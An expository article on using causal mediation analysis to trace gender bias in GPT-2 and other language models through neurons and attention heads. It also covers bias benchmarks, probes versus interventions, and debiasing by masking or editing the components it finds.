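# Causal mediation analysis of gender bias in language models, and debiasing by changing the neurons and attention heads it finds

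## Gender bias in language models and the parts that could carry it

Gender bias in a language model is a tendency to link gender-neutral words, mostly the names of occupations, with one gender. Causal mediation analysis is a method for finding which internal parts of the model link a word such as "nurse" to a predicted pronoun. Researchers record one part's activity while the model processes one sentence, copy it in while the model processes another, and measure how much the prediction changes. Several groups have switched off, retrained or rewritten the parts identified this way, hoping to reduce the bias without changing the rest of the model.

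Given some text, a language model assigns a probability to every word that could come next. *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP* (Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues, 2020) mainly studies GPT-2, an English model from OpenAI, and its running example is "The nurse said that". The model gives "she" a probability of about 22.4% and "he" about 3.1%. The paper's bias measure is the probability of the pronoun that goes against the stereotype divided by the probability of the pronoun that fits it, here 3.1/22.4, or about 0.14. An unbiased model would score 1, and a score below 1 means the model favours the stereotypical pronoun. The ratio leaves out all other words, which together have roughly three quarters of the probability.

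After "The man said that", the same model gives "he" a probability of 31.5% and "she" 2.4%. That gap is larger than the one for "nurse", but it isn't bias, because "man" is male by definition. Gender is factual when it is part of a word's meaning, as with "man" or "actress", and stereotypical when it is only a social association, as with "nurse". A fix that made "he" and "she" equally likely after "actress" would make the model worse at English.

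Limisiewicz, Mareček and Musil (2023), in *Debiasing Algorithm through Model Adaptation*, built this distinction into their measure. They took a published list of professions in which each word has a factual score and a stereotypical score, both running from −1 (female) to 1 (male). "Lifeguard", for instance, has a factual score of 0 and a stereotypical score of 0.6. For each prompt they computed *y*, the probability of "he" minus the probability of "she", and then fitted a straight-line model across all the professions:

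*y* = *a*ₛ · (stereotypical score) + *a*_f · (factual score) + *b*

The coefficient *a*ₛ measures the effect of the stereotype, *a*_f the effect of the word's meaning, and *b* a general lean towards "he" whatever the profession. For the smallest model of Meta's LLaMA family, with 7 billion parameters, the three values were 0.235, 0.320 and 0.072. So a word that is neutral by definition but fully male by stereotype would get "he" with a probability about 31 percentage points above that of "she". The fit is moderate and accounts for about half of the variation between prompts. A good fix should bring *a*ₛ to zero and leave *a*_f unchanged.

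Both measures treat gender as a choice between "he" and "she". Vig and colleagues also ran their analysis with "they" as the neutral pronoun, but could not separate the singular "they" from the plural. In "the accountant said that they must pay taxes", for example, "they" could mean the accountant or other people.

### From the word to the pronoun

GPT-2 and LLaMA are both transformers, the design behind most current language models, and they handle "The nurse said that" in the same broad way. The model first replaces each word with a vector, a long list of numbers called an embedding. (Strictly it works with tokens, which may be pieces of words.) It then passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, describe each layer as two additions to the running vector *h* at every word:

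*h*′ = *h* + Attention(*h*), and then *h*″ = *h*′ + MLP(*h*′)

After the last layer, the model turns the vector at the final word, here "that", into probabilities for the next word. Each attention head and feed-forward layer only adds to this vector, so its final value is the embedding plus everything they have added, leaving aside some rescaling between steps. This is why we can speak of the contribution of a single part.

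Attention moves information between words. Each layer has several attention heads that work in parallel. For each word, a head assigns weights to that word and the words before it, all nonnegative and adding up to one. The head uses these weights to mix information from those positions, then adds the result to the current word's vector. The feed-forward layer, or MLP, expands the vector at each position, applies a nonlinear function and shrinks the result back to the vector's original size. It processes each position separately, so it can build or strengthen a gender signal only from information already at that position.

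*Identifying and Adapting Transformer-Components Responsible for Gender Bias* (Chintam, Beloch and colleagues, 2023) examines GPT-2 small, which has 12 layers, each with 12 attention heads and one MLP, so 144 heads in all. Chintam and colleagues point out that the prediction comes from the vector at "that", a word with no gender of its own, so some attention head must have brought the information there. The heads need not be the origin of the association. The link between "nurse" and "she" may already be present in the embedding of "nurse", an MLP at the position of "nurse" may create it, or an MLP at the end of the sentence may turn a vague trace of "nurse" into a push towards "she". All of these can happen at once, and only experiments can show how much each matters in a given model.

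"Neuron" has two meanings in this literature, and the difference matters when a study reports how many neurons it changed. Vig and colleagues mean one coordinate of the hidden state *h*, the vector at each word that passes from layer to layer, while other researchers mean one coordinate of the wider vector inside the MLP. In either sense, a neuron seldom serves only one purpose. Barez and colleagues call a neuron polysemantic if it responds strongly to several apparently unrelated concepts and affects the model's behaviour on all of them. Switching off a "gender neuron" may therefore also change how the model handles other concepts.

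### Finding gender information, and finding out whether the model uses it

An older way to look for gender in these vectors is the probing classifier, or probe, which Belinkov (2021) reviewed in *Probing Classifiers*. To look for occupational stereotypes in layer 5, for example, a researcher would run the model on many sentences about professions, save the layer-5 vectors, label each one as female- or male-stereotyped, and train a second, much smaller model to predict the label from the vector. If the small model predicts the label correctly for professions it was not trained on, the vectors contain information about the stereotype.

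But the researcher trains the probe after the language model is finished and without using the pronouns the model would predict, so the result is only a correlation between a vector and a label. Belinkov lists several ways this correlation can mislead. A flexible probe may memorize which words carry which label, and Hewitt and Liang showed how to catch this by giving the words random labels and checking whether the probe still does well. Ravichander and colleagues trained models on data in which a property was of no use for the task, and found that a probe could still learn to predict the property. Elazar and colleagues removed properties such as parts of speech from a model's vectors, and found that high probe accuracy did not reliably mean a large loss in the model's own predictions. But when Giulianelli and colleagues adjusted a model's hidden states in the direction a probe indicated,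 the model got better at matching verbs to their subjects. So probes sometimes find what a model uses, but their accuracy alone does not show when they have.

An intervention tests whether a component affects the model's output. The researcher keeps the text "The nurse said that", replaces the activation of one head or neuron with the value it takes in "The man said that", and lets the rest of the computation run. Nothing else is changed directly, so if "he" becomes more probable, replacing that activation caused the increase. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) therefore recommends using probes only to suggest which components might matter, and causal tests to confirm that they do.

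Probes and interventions sometimes give conflicting results. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) tested image models that count objects. In the middle layers, a probe recovered little of the count from the vectors at the objects' positions, yet swapping those vectors flipped the answer. In the final layer, the probe could read the count accurately, but swapping the vectors no longer affected the answer. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) compared features that affect only a probe with features that affect both the probe and the model's output. Removing the shared features flipped the output far more often than removing the same number of probe-only or random features.

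An intervention such as a swap shows that a component affects the pronoun, but not what information the component holds. It may also reveal only one of several routes to the pronoun. Barez and colleagues warn that even confirming a mechanism does not guarantee control over the behaviour.

### The tests

Later sections rely on five tests of gender bias. Vig and colleagues assembled the Professions dataset for their own analysis. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2018) introduced WinoBias in *Gender Bias in Coreference Resolution*. Rudinger, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018) introduced Winogender at the same time, in a paper with almost the same title, *Gender Bias in Coreference Resolution*. *CrowS-Pairs* (Nangia, Vania and colleagues, 2020) and *StereoSet* (Nadeem, Bethke and Reddy, 2020) introduced the datasets of the same names, which cover race, religion and other categories as well as gender.

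| Test | Example | Unbiased score |
|---|---|---|
| Professions | "The nurse said that", followed by "he" or "she" | Probability ratio of 1 |
| WinoBias | "The nurse notified the patient that his shift would be ending in an hour": whose shift? | Accuracy gap of 0 between stereotypical and anti-stereotypical sentences |
| Winogender | "The paramedic performed CPR on the passenger even though she/he/they knew…": who knew? | Difference of 0 between female and male pronouns |
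| CrowS-Pairs | A discovery "you wouldn't expect from a female astrophysicist", against the same sentence with "male" | Stereotyping sentence more probable in 50% of pairs |
| StereoSet | "Girls tend to be more ___ than boys": soft, determined or fish | Stereotype more probable than anti-stereotype in 50% of cases |

The Professions dataset combines 17 sentence templates with 169 professions to make 2,873 prompts. Chintam and colleagues used a larger version with 299 professions and 5,083 prompts, so results reported "on Professions" do not always come from the same set of prompts.

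WinoBias and Winogender are tests of coreference, the task of working out which person a pronoun refers to. WinoBias has 3,160 sentences built from 40 occupations, each with two occupations or roles. In half of them, the correct answer links the pronoun to an occupation stereotyped as that gender, and in the other half it goes against the stereotype. In the table's example, "his" refers to the nurse, so the sentence is anti-stereotypical. A system passes if it is equally accurate on both halves, regardless of its overall accuracy. Winogender has 720 sentences and 60 occupations, and each sentence pairs one occupation with a bystander such as "the passenger". Its sentences come in sets that differ only in the pronoun, and the right answer never depends on the pronoun's gender. Rudinger and colleagues checked this with human readers, who gave the intended answer 94.9% of the time, whereas a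 rule-based program of the period changed its answer with the pronoun in 68% of the male–female pairs. They also cautioned that the test can demonstrate bias but cannot prove its absence. *WinoPron* (2024) revises Winogender to correct its treatment of "she" and "her", or "he" and "him", as interchangeable.

A model that only predicts the next word does not resolve coreference directly, so Vig and colleagues rewrote part of WinoBias and Winogender as sentences to complete. After "The nurse examined the farmer for injuries because she", the continuation "was caring" implies that "she" is the nurse, while "was screaming" implies that "she" is the farmer. The score is again a ratio of probabilities. Only 290 WinoBias examples and 44 Winogender examples fitted this form.

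CrowS-Pairs consists of 1,508 pairs of sentences written by crowdworkers in the United States, 262 of them about gender. The sentences in a pair are identical except for the words that name the group. Nangia and colleagues compared the probability of the shared words given the group words, so that a model would not score as biased just because one group's name is more common in its training text. BERT scored 58.0% on the gender pairs. The method suits models like BERT, which fill in a gap using the words on both sides of it. Researchers can use plain log-probabilities for GPT-style models, according to *Datasets for Fairness in Language Models* (2025). That approach compares whole sentences, so word frequency can affect the score, and the two kinds of score are not strictly comparable.

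In StereoSet each item has a stereotypical, an anti-stereotypical and a meaningless option. The third option is there because a model that chose at random would get a perfect stereotype score of 50. Nadeem and colleagues therefore also report a language modelling score, the percentage of cases in which the model finds a meaningful option more probable than the meaningless one (ideally 100), and combine the two:

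icat = language modelling score × min(stereotype score, 100 − stereotype score) / 50

An ideal model gets 100 and a random one 50. Before debiasing, LLaMA 7B had a language modelling score of 95.5 and a stereotype score of 71.9 on the gender items Limisiewicz and colleagues used. Its combined score is therefore 95.5 × 28.1 / 50, or 53.7. This is barely above the score of a random model, even though LLaMA 7B almost always ranks the meaningless option below the meaningful ones.

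### Perplexity, fine-tuning and swapped data

Perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts ordinary text, is the usual check on whether a fix has damaged the model in general. A perplexity of 26, about what LLaMA 7B has on a collection of Wikipedia articles, corresponds to the uncertainty of choosing among 26 equally likely words at every step.

Fine-tuning means training an already trained model further, usually on a smaller and more carefully chosen set of texts. Ordinary fine-tuning can change all the model's weights, while parameter-efficient fine-tuning changes only some of them, or adds a few new ones and trains those.

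Counterfactual data augmentation adds a copy of the training text with the gendered words swapped. Zhao and colleagues did this for a corpus in which over 80% of the people referred to by a gendered pronoun were male, and in which mentions of men were more than twice as likely as mentions of women to include a job title. Their rules turned "she" into "he" and "mother" into "father", and replaced names with neutral placeholders, so that "John went to his house" became "E1 went to her house". They then trained on both texts. In the combined text, an occupation appears equally often with male and female pronouns, while what the sentences say about the work stays the same.

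## Tracing gender bias through GPT-2 by causal mediation analysis

Causal mediation analysis comes from statistics, where researchers use it to separate the routes by which a treatment produces its result. *Direct and Indirect Effects* (Pearl, 2013; first published in 2001) gives the example of a drug that causes headaches. Patients with headaches tend to take aspirin, which may affect the disease or change how well the drug works. The drug can therefore affect recovery both directly and through the aspirin, which is the mediator.

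The total effect of the drug is the difference in recovery between taking it and not taking it, when patients use aspirin as they please. The natural direct effect is the change in recovery when a patient takes the drug but only as much aspirin as he would have taken without it. The natural indirect effect is the change when he goes without the drug but takes as much aspirin as the drug would have led him to take. "Natural" means that each patient keeps a level of aspirin he would have chosen himself, whereas a "controlled" effect fixes one dose for everyone. Robins and Greenland defined the direct effect this way in 1992 and called it "pure". According to *Causal Etiology of the Research of James M. Robins* (2015), Pearl kept the definition but renamed the effect.

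The direct and indirect effects need not add up to the total effect. Pearl describes a patient who takes aspirin only when he is on a drug, and for whom the drug works only together with aspirin. If he takes the drug without aspirin, he stays ill, so the natural direct effect is zero. If aspirin alone does nothing for the disease, the natural indirect effect is also zero, yet the drug cures him in ordinary use because he takes aspirin with it. In a linear system, the two effects always sum to the total.

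These quantities are hard to measure in people, because nobody can observe how much aspirin an untreated patient would have taken under treatment. With a language model, a researcher can run the same sentence as often as necessary and change any part of the computation. One reviewer for NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference, worried that an unmeasured cause might influence both the mediator and the outcome. Researchers who can only observe face this problem, but setting the mediator directly in a trained model removes most of the concern.

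### The three effects for "nurse" and "man"

Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues presented the method at NeurIPS in 2020 in *Investigating Gender Bias in Language Models Using Causal Mediation Analysis*. Their longer paper of the same year adds models, measures and analyses. A sentence takes the place of the patient, a change of word that of the drug, and a neuron or attention head that of the aspirin. The outcome, *y*(*u*), is the bias ratio of a sentence *u*, which is the probability of the anti-stereotypical pronoun divided by that of the stereotypical one.

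The change of word, which they call "set-gender", replaces an occupation with a word of the opposite factual gender. "Nurse" becomes "man" and "doctor" becomes "woman". Write *y*₀(*u*) for the ratio with the original word and *y*₁(*u*) for the ratio after the replacement. The total effect is the proportional change, averaged over all sentences:

TE = average of [ *y*₁(*u*) / *y*₀(*u*) − 1 ]

For "The nurse said that", *y*₀ is 3.1/22.4, or about 0.14, and for "The man said that", *y*₁ is 31.5/2.4, or about 13.1. The total effect for this sentence is 13.1/0.14 − 1, or about 92.6. Replacing "nurse" with "man" makes the ratio more than ninety times as large. If the replacement made no difference, the total effect would be zero.

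Vig and colleagues use a proportional change because the ratios vary so much between sentences. They checked their 17 sentence templates by replacing the occupation with "woman" or "man", as in "The man said that". The expected pronoun was more probable in every template, but the ratio varied widely. "She" was between 2.5 and 45.1 times as probable as "he" after "woman", and "he" was between 3.0 and 55.4 times as probable as "she" after "man".

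Now let *z* be a component of the model, *z*₀ its value in the original sentence and *z*₁ its value in the sentence with the replaced word. Then

NDE = average of [ *y*₁(*u*; *z* = *z*₀) / *y*₀(*u*) − 1 ]

NIE = average of [ *y*₀(*u*; *z* = *z*₁) / *y*₀(*u*) − 1 ]

For the natural direct effect, the input contains "man" but the component keeps the value it had for "nurse". For the natural indirect effect, the input contains "nurse" but the component has the value it would have for "man". Vig and colleagues rank components by the indirect effect, since it measures how much a single component can change the prediction when the input stays the same.

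### Neurons at the occupation, attention at the pronoun

The neuron experiments use the Professions prompts, and the mediator is one coordinate of the hidden state at the occupation word. To test a neuron, the researchers copy its value at "man" in "The man said that" into the same neuron at "nurse" in "The nurse said that". If GPT-2 then gave "he" a probability of 3.5% and "she" 21% (percentages invented for illustration), the ratio would be 0.167 instead of 0.138, and the neuron's indirect effect on that sentence would be about 0.2. The researchers repeat this for every neuron and every prompt, and can also overwrite many neurons at once. They kept only occupations that GPT-2's tokenizer encodes as a single token, so the two words occupy the same position in their sentences.

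Nanda, in *Attribution Patching*, calls the same kind of swap activation patching. A researcher can patch anything from one neuron at one word to the whole vector at that word. Causal tracing, a later variant, corrupts the prompt with noise instead of taking values from a second sentence.

For attention heads, Vig and colleagues used their rewritten WinoBias and Winogender sentences, whose prompts already contain the pronoun. For the prompt "The nurse examined the farmer for injuries because she", the ratio is the probability of "was screaming" (the farmer) divided by that of "was caring" (the nurse). Because these continuations have more than one word, they used the geometric mean of the word probabilities. The intervention replaced "she" with "he". If the model associates nurses with women and farmers with men, "he" should make "was screaming" more likely.

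The mediator here is a set of attention weights, which determine how much a head draws on each earlier word when it processes the pronoun. The researchers record the weights from the sentence with "he" and impose them on the sentence with "she". Intuitively, a head that attends to "nurse" from "she" and to "farmer" from "he" should have a large indirect effect. The swap changes only how much the head draws on each word, not the information it draws from that word.

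These attention results come from a filtered set of examples. Vig and colleagues dropped every example with a negative total effect, then the lowest quarter of those with a positive one. For GPT-2 small this left 87 of the 160 WinoBias development examples, which implies that swapping the pronoun moved the prediction against the stereotype in roughly 44 of the 160. Filtering more than doubles the average total effect, from 0.115 to 0.249. For DistilGPT-2, the smallest model, it raises the average from 0.012 to 0.118. The paper reports results with and without filtering, but its main results use the filtered set. It is reasonable to look for the mechanism in examples that show the effect, but the filtered averages should not be read as the amount of bias in the model.

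### Top-k and greedy selection

Ranking components individually does not show how many of them it takes to produce the whole effect, because two heads might duplicate or cancel each other's effects. Testing every group is impractical, since there are more than 700 trillion ways to choose ten of GPT-2 small's 144 heads.

Vig and colleagues therefore used two shortcuts. Top-k selection measures the effect of each component alone and takes the *k* strongest. It needs only one measurement per component, but it doesn't account for how components combine. Greedy selection starts with the strongest component. At each later step, it tests every remaining component together with those already chosen and adds the one that raises the joint effect most. Choosing ten of 144 heads this way takes about 1,400 measurements.

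Greedy selection is guaranteed to reach at least 1 − 1/*e*, or about 63%, of the best possible result when adding items has diminishing returns and never does harm. The researchers acknowledge that neither condition holds strictly for attention heads, since some heads lower the effect. The greedy set is therefore good but not necessarily the best, and a smaller set might do as well. Greedy selection was too slow for neurons, so the researchers used top-k selection in blocks of 96.

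### A few attention heads in the middle layers

In GPT-2 small, changing ten attention heads was enough to match the indirect effect of changing all 144 at once on WinoBias. The first six heads that the greedy method chose were all in layers 4 and 5 of the model's 12 layers. Matching the full effect took a similar proportion of heads in the other model sizes tested, between 6% and 8% on WinoBias and 4% or 5% on Winogender. A copy of GPT-2 small with random weights did not show this concentration, so it comes from training.

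Most of the other 134 heads contribute little, but many reduce the effect. The figure for all 144 heads is therefore a net effect, with the heads that favour the stereotype partly offset by those that counter it, and the ten heads alone match this net effect.

Vig and colleagues examined where the three strongest heads attend in the example about the nurse and the farmer. In layer 5, head 10 attends to the occupation stereotypically associated with the pronoun's gender, and head 8 attends to the words just after it. A head in layer 4 attends to the other occupation. Vig had already identified head 10 of layer 5 in earlier work, by visual inspection, as one that links pronouns to the people they refer to. The head therefore probably resolves pronouns in general rather than being specialized for bias, and it seems to use the stereotype as a clue when the sentence offers nothing better. Disabling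 it to reduce bias would risk damaging coreference too.

When the researchers changed all attention heads together, the indirect effect was larger than the direct effect in every size of GPT-2 except DistilGPT-2. Most of the effect of swapping the pronoun therefore passes through the attention weights. The rest may come from the pronoun itself. "He" might make "was caring" less likely whatever occupations came before it, which would also be a stereotype, but about men in general.

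The direct and indirect effects of the heads also came close to adding up to the total effect, which was surprising for a nonlinear model. They add up exactly if changing the head's weights shifts the ratio by the same amount in the "she" sentence as in the "he" sentence. Pearl's patient is far from meeting this condition, because aspirin helps him only if he also takes the drug. Vig and colleagues compared the two shifts for every head and every WinoBias example. A straight line fitted to the points had a slope of 1.04 and an intercept of zero, and it accounted for 78% of the variation. The heads therefore come close to meeting the condition on average, with a fair amount of scatter.

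### Neurons near the word embedding

Neuron effects were strongest in the word embedding (layer 0) and the first layer above it, and rose slightly again in the middle layers. In GPT-2 small, changing about 4% of neurons was enough to match the effect of changing all of them. That is about 400 of almost 10,000 neurons, counting 768 in each layer and including the embedding. Layers 0 and 1 contained 57% of those 400, though they hold only 15% of all neurons.

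Some of this concentration follows from the design. "The nurse said that" and "The man said that" differ in one word, and in layer 0 that word is represented only by its embedding. Overwriting all 768 coordinates of layer 0 is therefore the same as replacing "nurse" with "man" in the prompt. In any transformer, the layer 0 neurons, here fewer than 8% of the total, must produce the entire total effect. The experiment also shows that about half that number are enough, and that some of them are in higher layers. Later studies with other methods do not always find gender in the same places.

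Unlike heads, neurons in neighbouring layers are also not separate units. Each layer adds to the running vector, so a value written into coordinate 50 at one layer is largely still there at the next. When Vig and colleagues plotted the effects layer by layer, they saw vertical stripes, because the same coordinate had a similar effect in several consecutive layers. A count of important neurons can therefore include the same signal more than once.

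Changing all the neurons together had a much larger effect than the sum of the effects of changing them one at a time. In GPT-2 small, the neurons' separate indirect effects added up to 4.0, while the joint effect was 112.3. The corresponding figures were 3.5 and 116.0 in GPT-2 medium, and 2.9 and 225.2 in GPT-2 XL. Vig and colleagues call this synergism and conclude that neurons compound one another's effects. They conclude that attention heads work mostly independently, because the sum of the heads' separate effects differed from their joint effect by at most 11.3%.

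Part of that contrast probably comes from measuring effects as ratios. Suppose two neurons each triple the ratio, with no interaction between them. Each has an effect of 2, so the separate effects sum to 4, but together they multiply the ratio by nine, which is an effect of 8. The gap is smaller when the effects are small. Ten heads that each raise the ratio by 2% have a summed effect of 0.20 and a joint effect of 0.22, which is only about a tenth more. The attention effects in GPT-2 small are about this small, whereas the neuron effects are very large, so even components that behaved in the same way would look independent in the attention experiment and synergistic in the neuron experiment.

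Multiplication may not be the full explanation, however. For a single sentence in which the separate effects sum to 4.0, it could produce a joint effect of at most *e*⁴ − 1, or about 54, and the measured average is twice that. The comparison is rough because the averages mix sentences with very different effects. Either way, a neuron's individual effect is a poor guide to the effect of a fix that changes several hundred neurons together.

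### Model size and other architectures

The total effects for the different sizes of GPT-2 were as follows, with the WinoBias and Winogender figures again from the filtered examples.

| Model | Parameters | WinoBias | Winogender | Professions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, random weights | 117 million | 0.07 | 0.05 | 0.12 |
| DistilGPT-2 | 82 million | 0.12 | 0.08 | 130.9 |
| GPT-2 small | 117 million | 0.25 | 0.10 | 112.3 |
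| GPT-2 medium | 345 million | 0.77 | 0.32 | 115.9 |
| GPT-2 large | 774 million | 0.75 | 0.36 | 96.9 |
| GPT-2 XL | 1,558 million | 1.05 | 0.34 | 225.2 |

Vig and colleagues say that larger models are more sensitive to gender bias, and suggest that a model which imitates its training text more accurately will also pick up more of the text's biases. The trend is fairly clear on WinoBias, but there is hardly any trend on Professions. The effect on Professions is smaller in GPT-2 large than in DistilGPT-2, which has about a tenth of the parameters, and only GPT-2 XL stands out. The effects are near zero on all three tests in the model with random weights, so they come from training.

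The paper repeats parts of the analysis on five more models. Two of them, Transformer-XL and XLNet, predict text from left to right in these tests, as GPT-2 does. Their attention results resemble GPT-2's, with a few strong heads and direct and indirect effects that roughly add up to the total effect. But none of the five models shows GPT-2's sharp drop in neuron effects after the embedding. In most of them the effects decline gradually towards the top, and in Transformer-XL they rise through the first third of the layers. Vig and colleagues don't explain the difference, but it suggests that the location of the strongest neurons is specific to GPT-2, and that a fix aimed at the lowest layers might miss them in another model.

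BERT, DistilBERT and RoBERTa are gap-filling models, so they have no natural way to assign a probability to a phrase such as "was screaming" after a prompt. The researchers tried six ways of scoring the phrase, which differ in how much of it the model sees and in whether the input has the start and end markers used in training. For the large version of BERT, the total effect on WinoBias ranged from 0.30 to 0.95 depending on the scheme, and the effects looked concentrated in a few attention heads under one scheme but not under another.

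The paper also reports that larger versions of the same model generally have larger total effects in these families. But in its own Professions results for the gap-filling models, the effect falls from 3.7 in BERT base to 1.8 in BERT large, and from 29.6 to 1.8 from base to large in RoBERTa.

### Gender, or the stereotype?

The set-gender intervention replaces a word of stereotypical gender with a word of factual gender. The total effect therefore mixes two things. In the example, the ratio changes by a factor of about 95 before rounding, and this factor is the product of two others:

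(31.5 / 2.4) × (22.4 / 3.1) ≈ 13.1 × 7.2

The 7.2 comes from "nurse" and measures the stereotype. The 13.1 comes from "man" and measures the model's correct knowledge that men are usually called "he". On a logarithmic scale, this ordinary knowledge of English accounts for more than half of the effect.

A model could treat "man" exactly as GPT-2 does but give "he" and "she" equal probability after "nurse". It would have no bias on this sentence by the paper's ratio, but its total effect would be 13.1 − 1, or 12.1. Mediation analysis would find neurons with indirect effects in this model too, because something has to carry the difference between "nurse" and "man" to the pronoun. The total effect would be zero only if the model responded to "man" just as it did to "nurse", which would make it a worse model of English and not necessarily a fairer one.

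The formulas measure how heavily the model's output depends on the feature the researcher changed, whether or not it should. *Causal Analysis of Syntactic Agreement Mechanisms in Neural Language Models* (Finlayson, Shieber and colleagues, 2021) applied them to grammar, replacing "author" with "authors" and measuring how the probabilities of the singular and plural verb changed. When subject and verb were next to each other, GPT-2's total effects were between 1,000 and 5,000, far above anything in the gender experiments. These large effects are not a bias, because the model is getting the verb right.

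Finlayson and colleagues also faced this mixing, because their total effect combines the model's preference after a singular subject with its preference after a plural one. They introduced a second measure that separates the two, and found that GPT-2's preference for the correct verb form is consistently stronger after plural subjects. The gender study has no similar measure to separate "nurse" from "man", although the ratio *y*₀ alone would provide half of it. Limisiewicz and colleagues later used a regression on separate stereotype and definition scores, which separates the two more fully.

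A NeurIPS reviewer similarly complained that the paper neither defined bias nor connected the treatment effect to it, but recommended a clear acceptance after the authors' response. Another reviewer observed that the templates test bias only at the level of single words. Verbs have gender associations too, so "cried" may be part of the reason GPT-2 continues "The nurse cried because" with "she".

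In the method's favour, the researchers left words such as "actress" and "waiter" out of the total effects, so only "man" and "woman" bring in factual gender. Within one template, every female-stereotyped occupation is compared with the same word, "man", so differences between their total effects must come from the occupations. These differences follow human opinion to some degree. The logarithm of the total effect correlated with people's gender ratings of the occupations at 0.35 to 0.45, depending on the model. The total effect is therefore more useful for comparing "nurse" with "dancer" than for stating how biased GPT-2 is.

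The objection mostly doesn't apply to the attention experiments, because both occupations stay in the sentence and only the pronoun changes. "She" and "he" have factual gender, but nothing in the meaning of "nurse" or "farmer" connects either occupation to either pronoun. A model without stereotypes should continue the sentence the same way after either pronoun, so its total effect would be zero. In this respect, the results for attention heads are better evidence about stereotypes than the results for neurons, even though the heads' effects are hundreds of times smaller.

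The safest interpretation of the neuron results is that the method finds neurons through which stereotypical or factual gender information can influence the pronoun. Both kinds may well pass through the same neurons. If so, the method has found the right neurons, but suppressing them will also weaken the link between "man" and "he". If the two kinds pass through different neurons, some of the top-ranked neurons may have nothing to do with the stereotype about nurses. Vig and colleagues did not run the comparison that would distinguish between these possibilities.

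### What dominates the average

The total effect on Professions is an average of ratios, so a few very large ratios can outweigh many ordinary ones. When the anti-stereotypical pronoun has a tiny probability for an occupation, the denominator is tiny and the effect is in the hundreds. The longer paper splits the average by stereotype and reports 129.4 for female-stereotyped occupations and 15.2 for male-stereotyped ones in GPT-2 small. The gap is much narrower in GPT-2 medium, where the averages are 120.6 and 94.8. The paper attributes the difference to female-stereotyped occupations being more strongly stereotyped.

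These figures are hard to reconcile with the paper's list of occupations. Without the words that are gendered by definition, the list has 26 female-stereotyped occupations and 122 male-stereotyped ones. If the female group averaged 129.4 and the male group 15.2, the overall average would be about 35, not the reported 112.3. To reach 112.3, the group with the high average would have to make up about 85% of the examples. For the other models, it would have to make up 81% or 82%. Male-stereotyped occupations make up a similar share of the list (82%). Perhaps the column labels are reversed, or perhaps they refer to the word put in ("woman" or "man") and not to the occupation taken out. In either case, the high figure would belong to occupations such as "doctor", and the suggested explanation about women's occupations would no longer apply.

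Whichever group it is, the imbalance in GPT-2 small is more than eightfold, and almost all of the average comes from one group. Ranking neurons by average indirect effect has the same weakness, because it favours neurons that matter for the sentences with extreme ratios, which may not be the ones that matter for most occupations.

Vig and colleagues report that the findings hold under other measures. They rescale the probabilities of "he" and "she" to add up to one, then compare the distributions before and after the intervention in three ways. The first is the difference in bias. The second is the total variation distance, which with two pronouns is the change in the rescaled probability of "he". The third is the logarithm of the largest ratio by which either pronoun's probability changes. In the running example, the rescaled probability of "he" is 0.12 after "nurse" and 0.93 after "man",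 so the total variation distance is 0.81. This distance can't exceed 1, which prevents any single sentence from dominating the average.

With these measures, the strongest heads and layers stay broadly the same. The effects are less concentrated in absolute terms, but their relative pattern remains, including for the neurons of GPT-2 small on Professions. This is good evidence that the location of the effects does not depend on extreme ratios, but weaker support for the claims about size. On WinoBias, the original measure is almost nine times as large in GPT-2 XL as in DistilGPT-2, while the total variation distance rises only from 0.36 to 0.46. The tables of total effects under the other measures cover WinoBias and Winogender but not Professions, where the problem of extreme ratios is worst, and they do not give separate figures for male- and female-stereotyped occupations.

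Using a different measure also cannot remove factual gender from the comparison, because all of the measures still compare "nurse" with "man". The imaginary model that gives the two pronouns equal probability after "nurse" would still have a total variation distance of 0.43.

### From tracing to a fix

The conference paper describes the method as "a first step toward the active debiasing" of language models, and one of its reviewers asked whether mediation analysis could be used to build a model free of bias. The longer paper suggests that the analysis could show "where and how to intervene". Vig and colleagues did not permanently change any model in either version, and they did not measure how much bias would remain after such a change or how it would affect the model's other abilities.

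The swap cannot itself debias the model, because it needs a second sentence to supply the new values and it overshoots. When every neuron at "nurse" is given its value for "man", the ratio rises from 0.14 to 13.1, so the model favours "he" more strongly than it previously favoured "she". The indirect effects do not show which neurons to change, or by how much, to reach an unbiased ratio of 1. Anyone who wants to use the tracing for debiasing has to choose a new value for each neuron, or a new set of weights, that works for every sentence the model will process.

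## Changing or switching off the neurons found

Anyone who wants to reduce bias by changing neurons has to decide which neurons to change and what values to give them. Vig and colleagues ranked neurons by how much the output changed when they replaced a neuron's value with its value from another sentence. Some later researchers also measured changes in the output, and some estimated them from gradients. Others looked only at how neurons respond to different kinds of text, which shows what a neuron reacts to but not whether the predicted pronoun depends on it. Most of these researchers set the chosen neurons to zero.

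### Learning which neurons flip the pronoun

*Sparse Interventions in Language Models with Differentiable Masking* (De Cao, Schmid and colleagues, 2021) looked for a small group of neurons that together reverse a model's choice of pronoun. The model was an LSTM, an older kind of network that reads a sentence one word at a time and carries a hidden state from each word to the next. It has two layers of 650 neurons each, where a neuron is one coordinate of the hidden state.

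At the occupation word, the method replaces the hidden state *h* with

*ĥ* = (1 − *m*) · *h* + *m* · *b*

Here *m* is a mask with a 0 or a 1 for each neuron, and *b* is a list of replacement values. A neuron with a 0 keeps its own value, and a neuron with a 1 takes its value from *b*. In mediation analysis the replacement values come from a second sentence, but here the method learns them, together with the mask, by making this ratio as small as possible:

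*p*(*d*) / *p*(*t*)

where *d* is the pronoun the model originally preferred and *t* is the other one. A limit on the number of 1s keeps the group of neurons small. The search uses gradients, which don't work with strict zeros and ones, so the mask can take values in between during training, and the researchers round it afterwards. They also add a penalty for changing the model's predictions elsewhere in the sentence.

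Like mediation analysis, this method chooses neurons by their effect on the output, but it optimizes the whole group together instead of ranking neurons one at a time. Chintam and colleagues later used a version called DiffMask+ on attention heads.

The researchers trained the mask on 2,673 of the Professions prompts and tested it on the other 200. Changing an average of 5.7 of the 1,300 neurons at only the occupation word flipped the pronoun in 95.8% of cases. Changing about three neurons at every word flipped it every time, but altered the model's other predictions more. The average KL divergence from the original predictions, which is zero when nothing changes, was 0.075, compared with 0.009 for the change at a single word.

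De Cao and colleagues call the percentage of flips "accuracy", but a flip does not necessarily reduce bias. Their objective rewards making the other pronoun as probable as possible, so a model that had favoured "he" after "economist" could end up favouring "she" just as strongly. To remove the bias, they would have had to train towards equal probabilities for the two pronouns. The experiment does show that a few neurons can control which pronoun this model favours.

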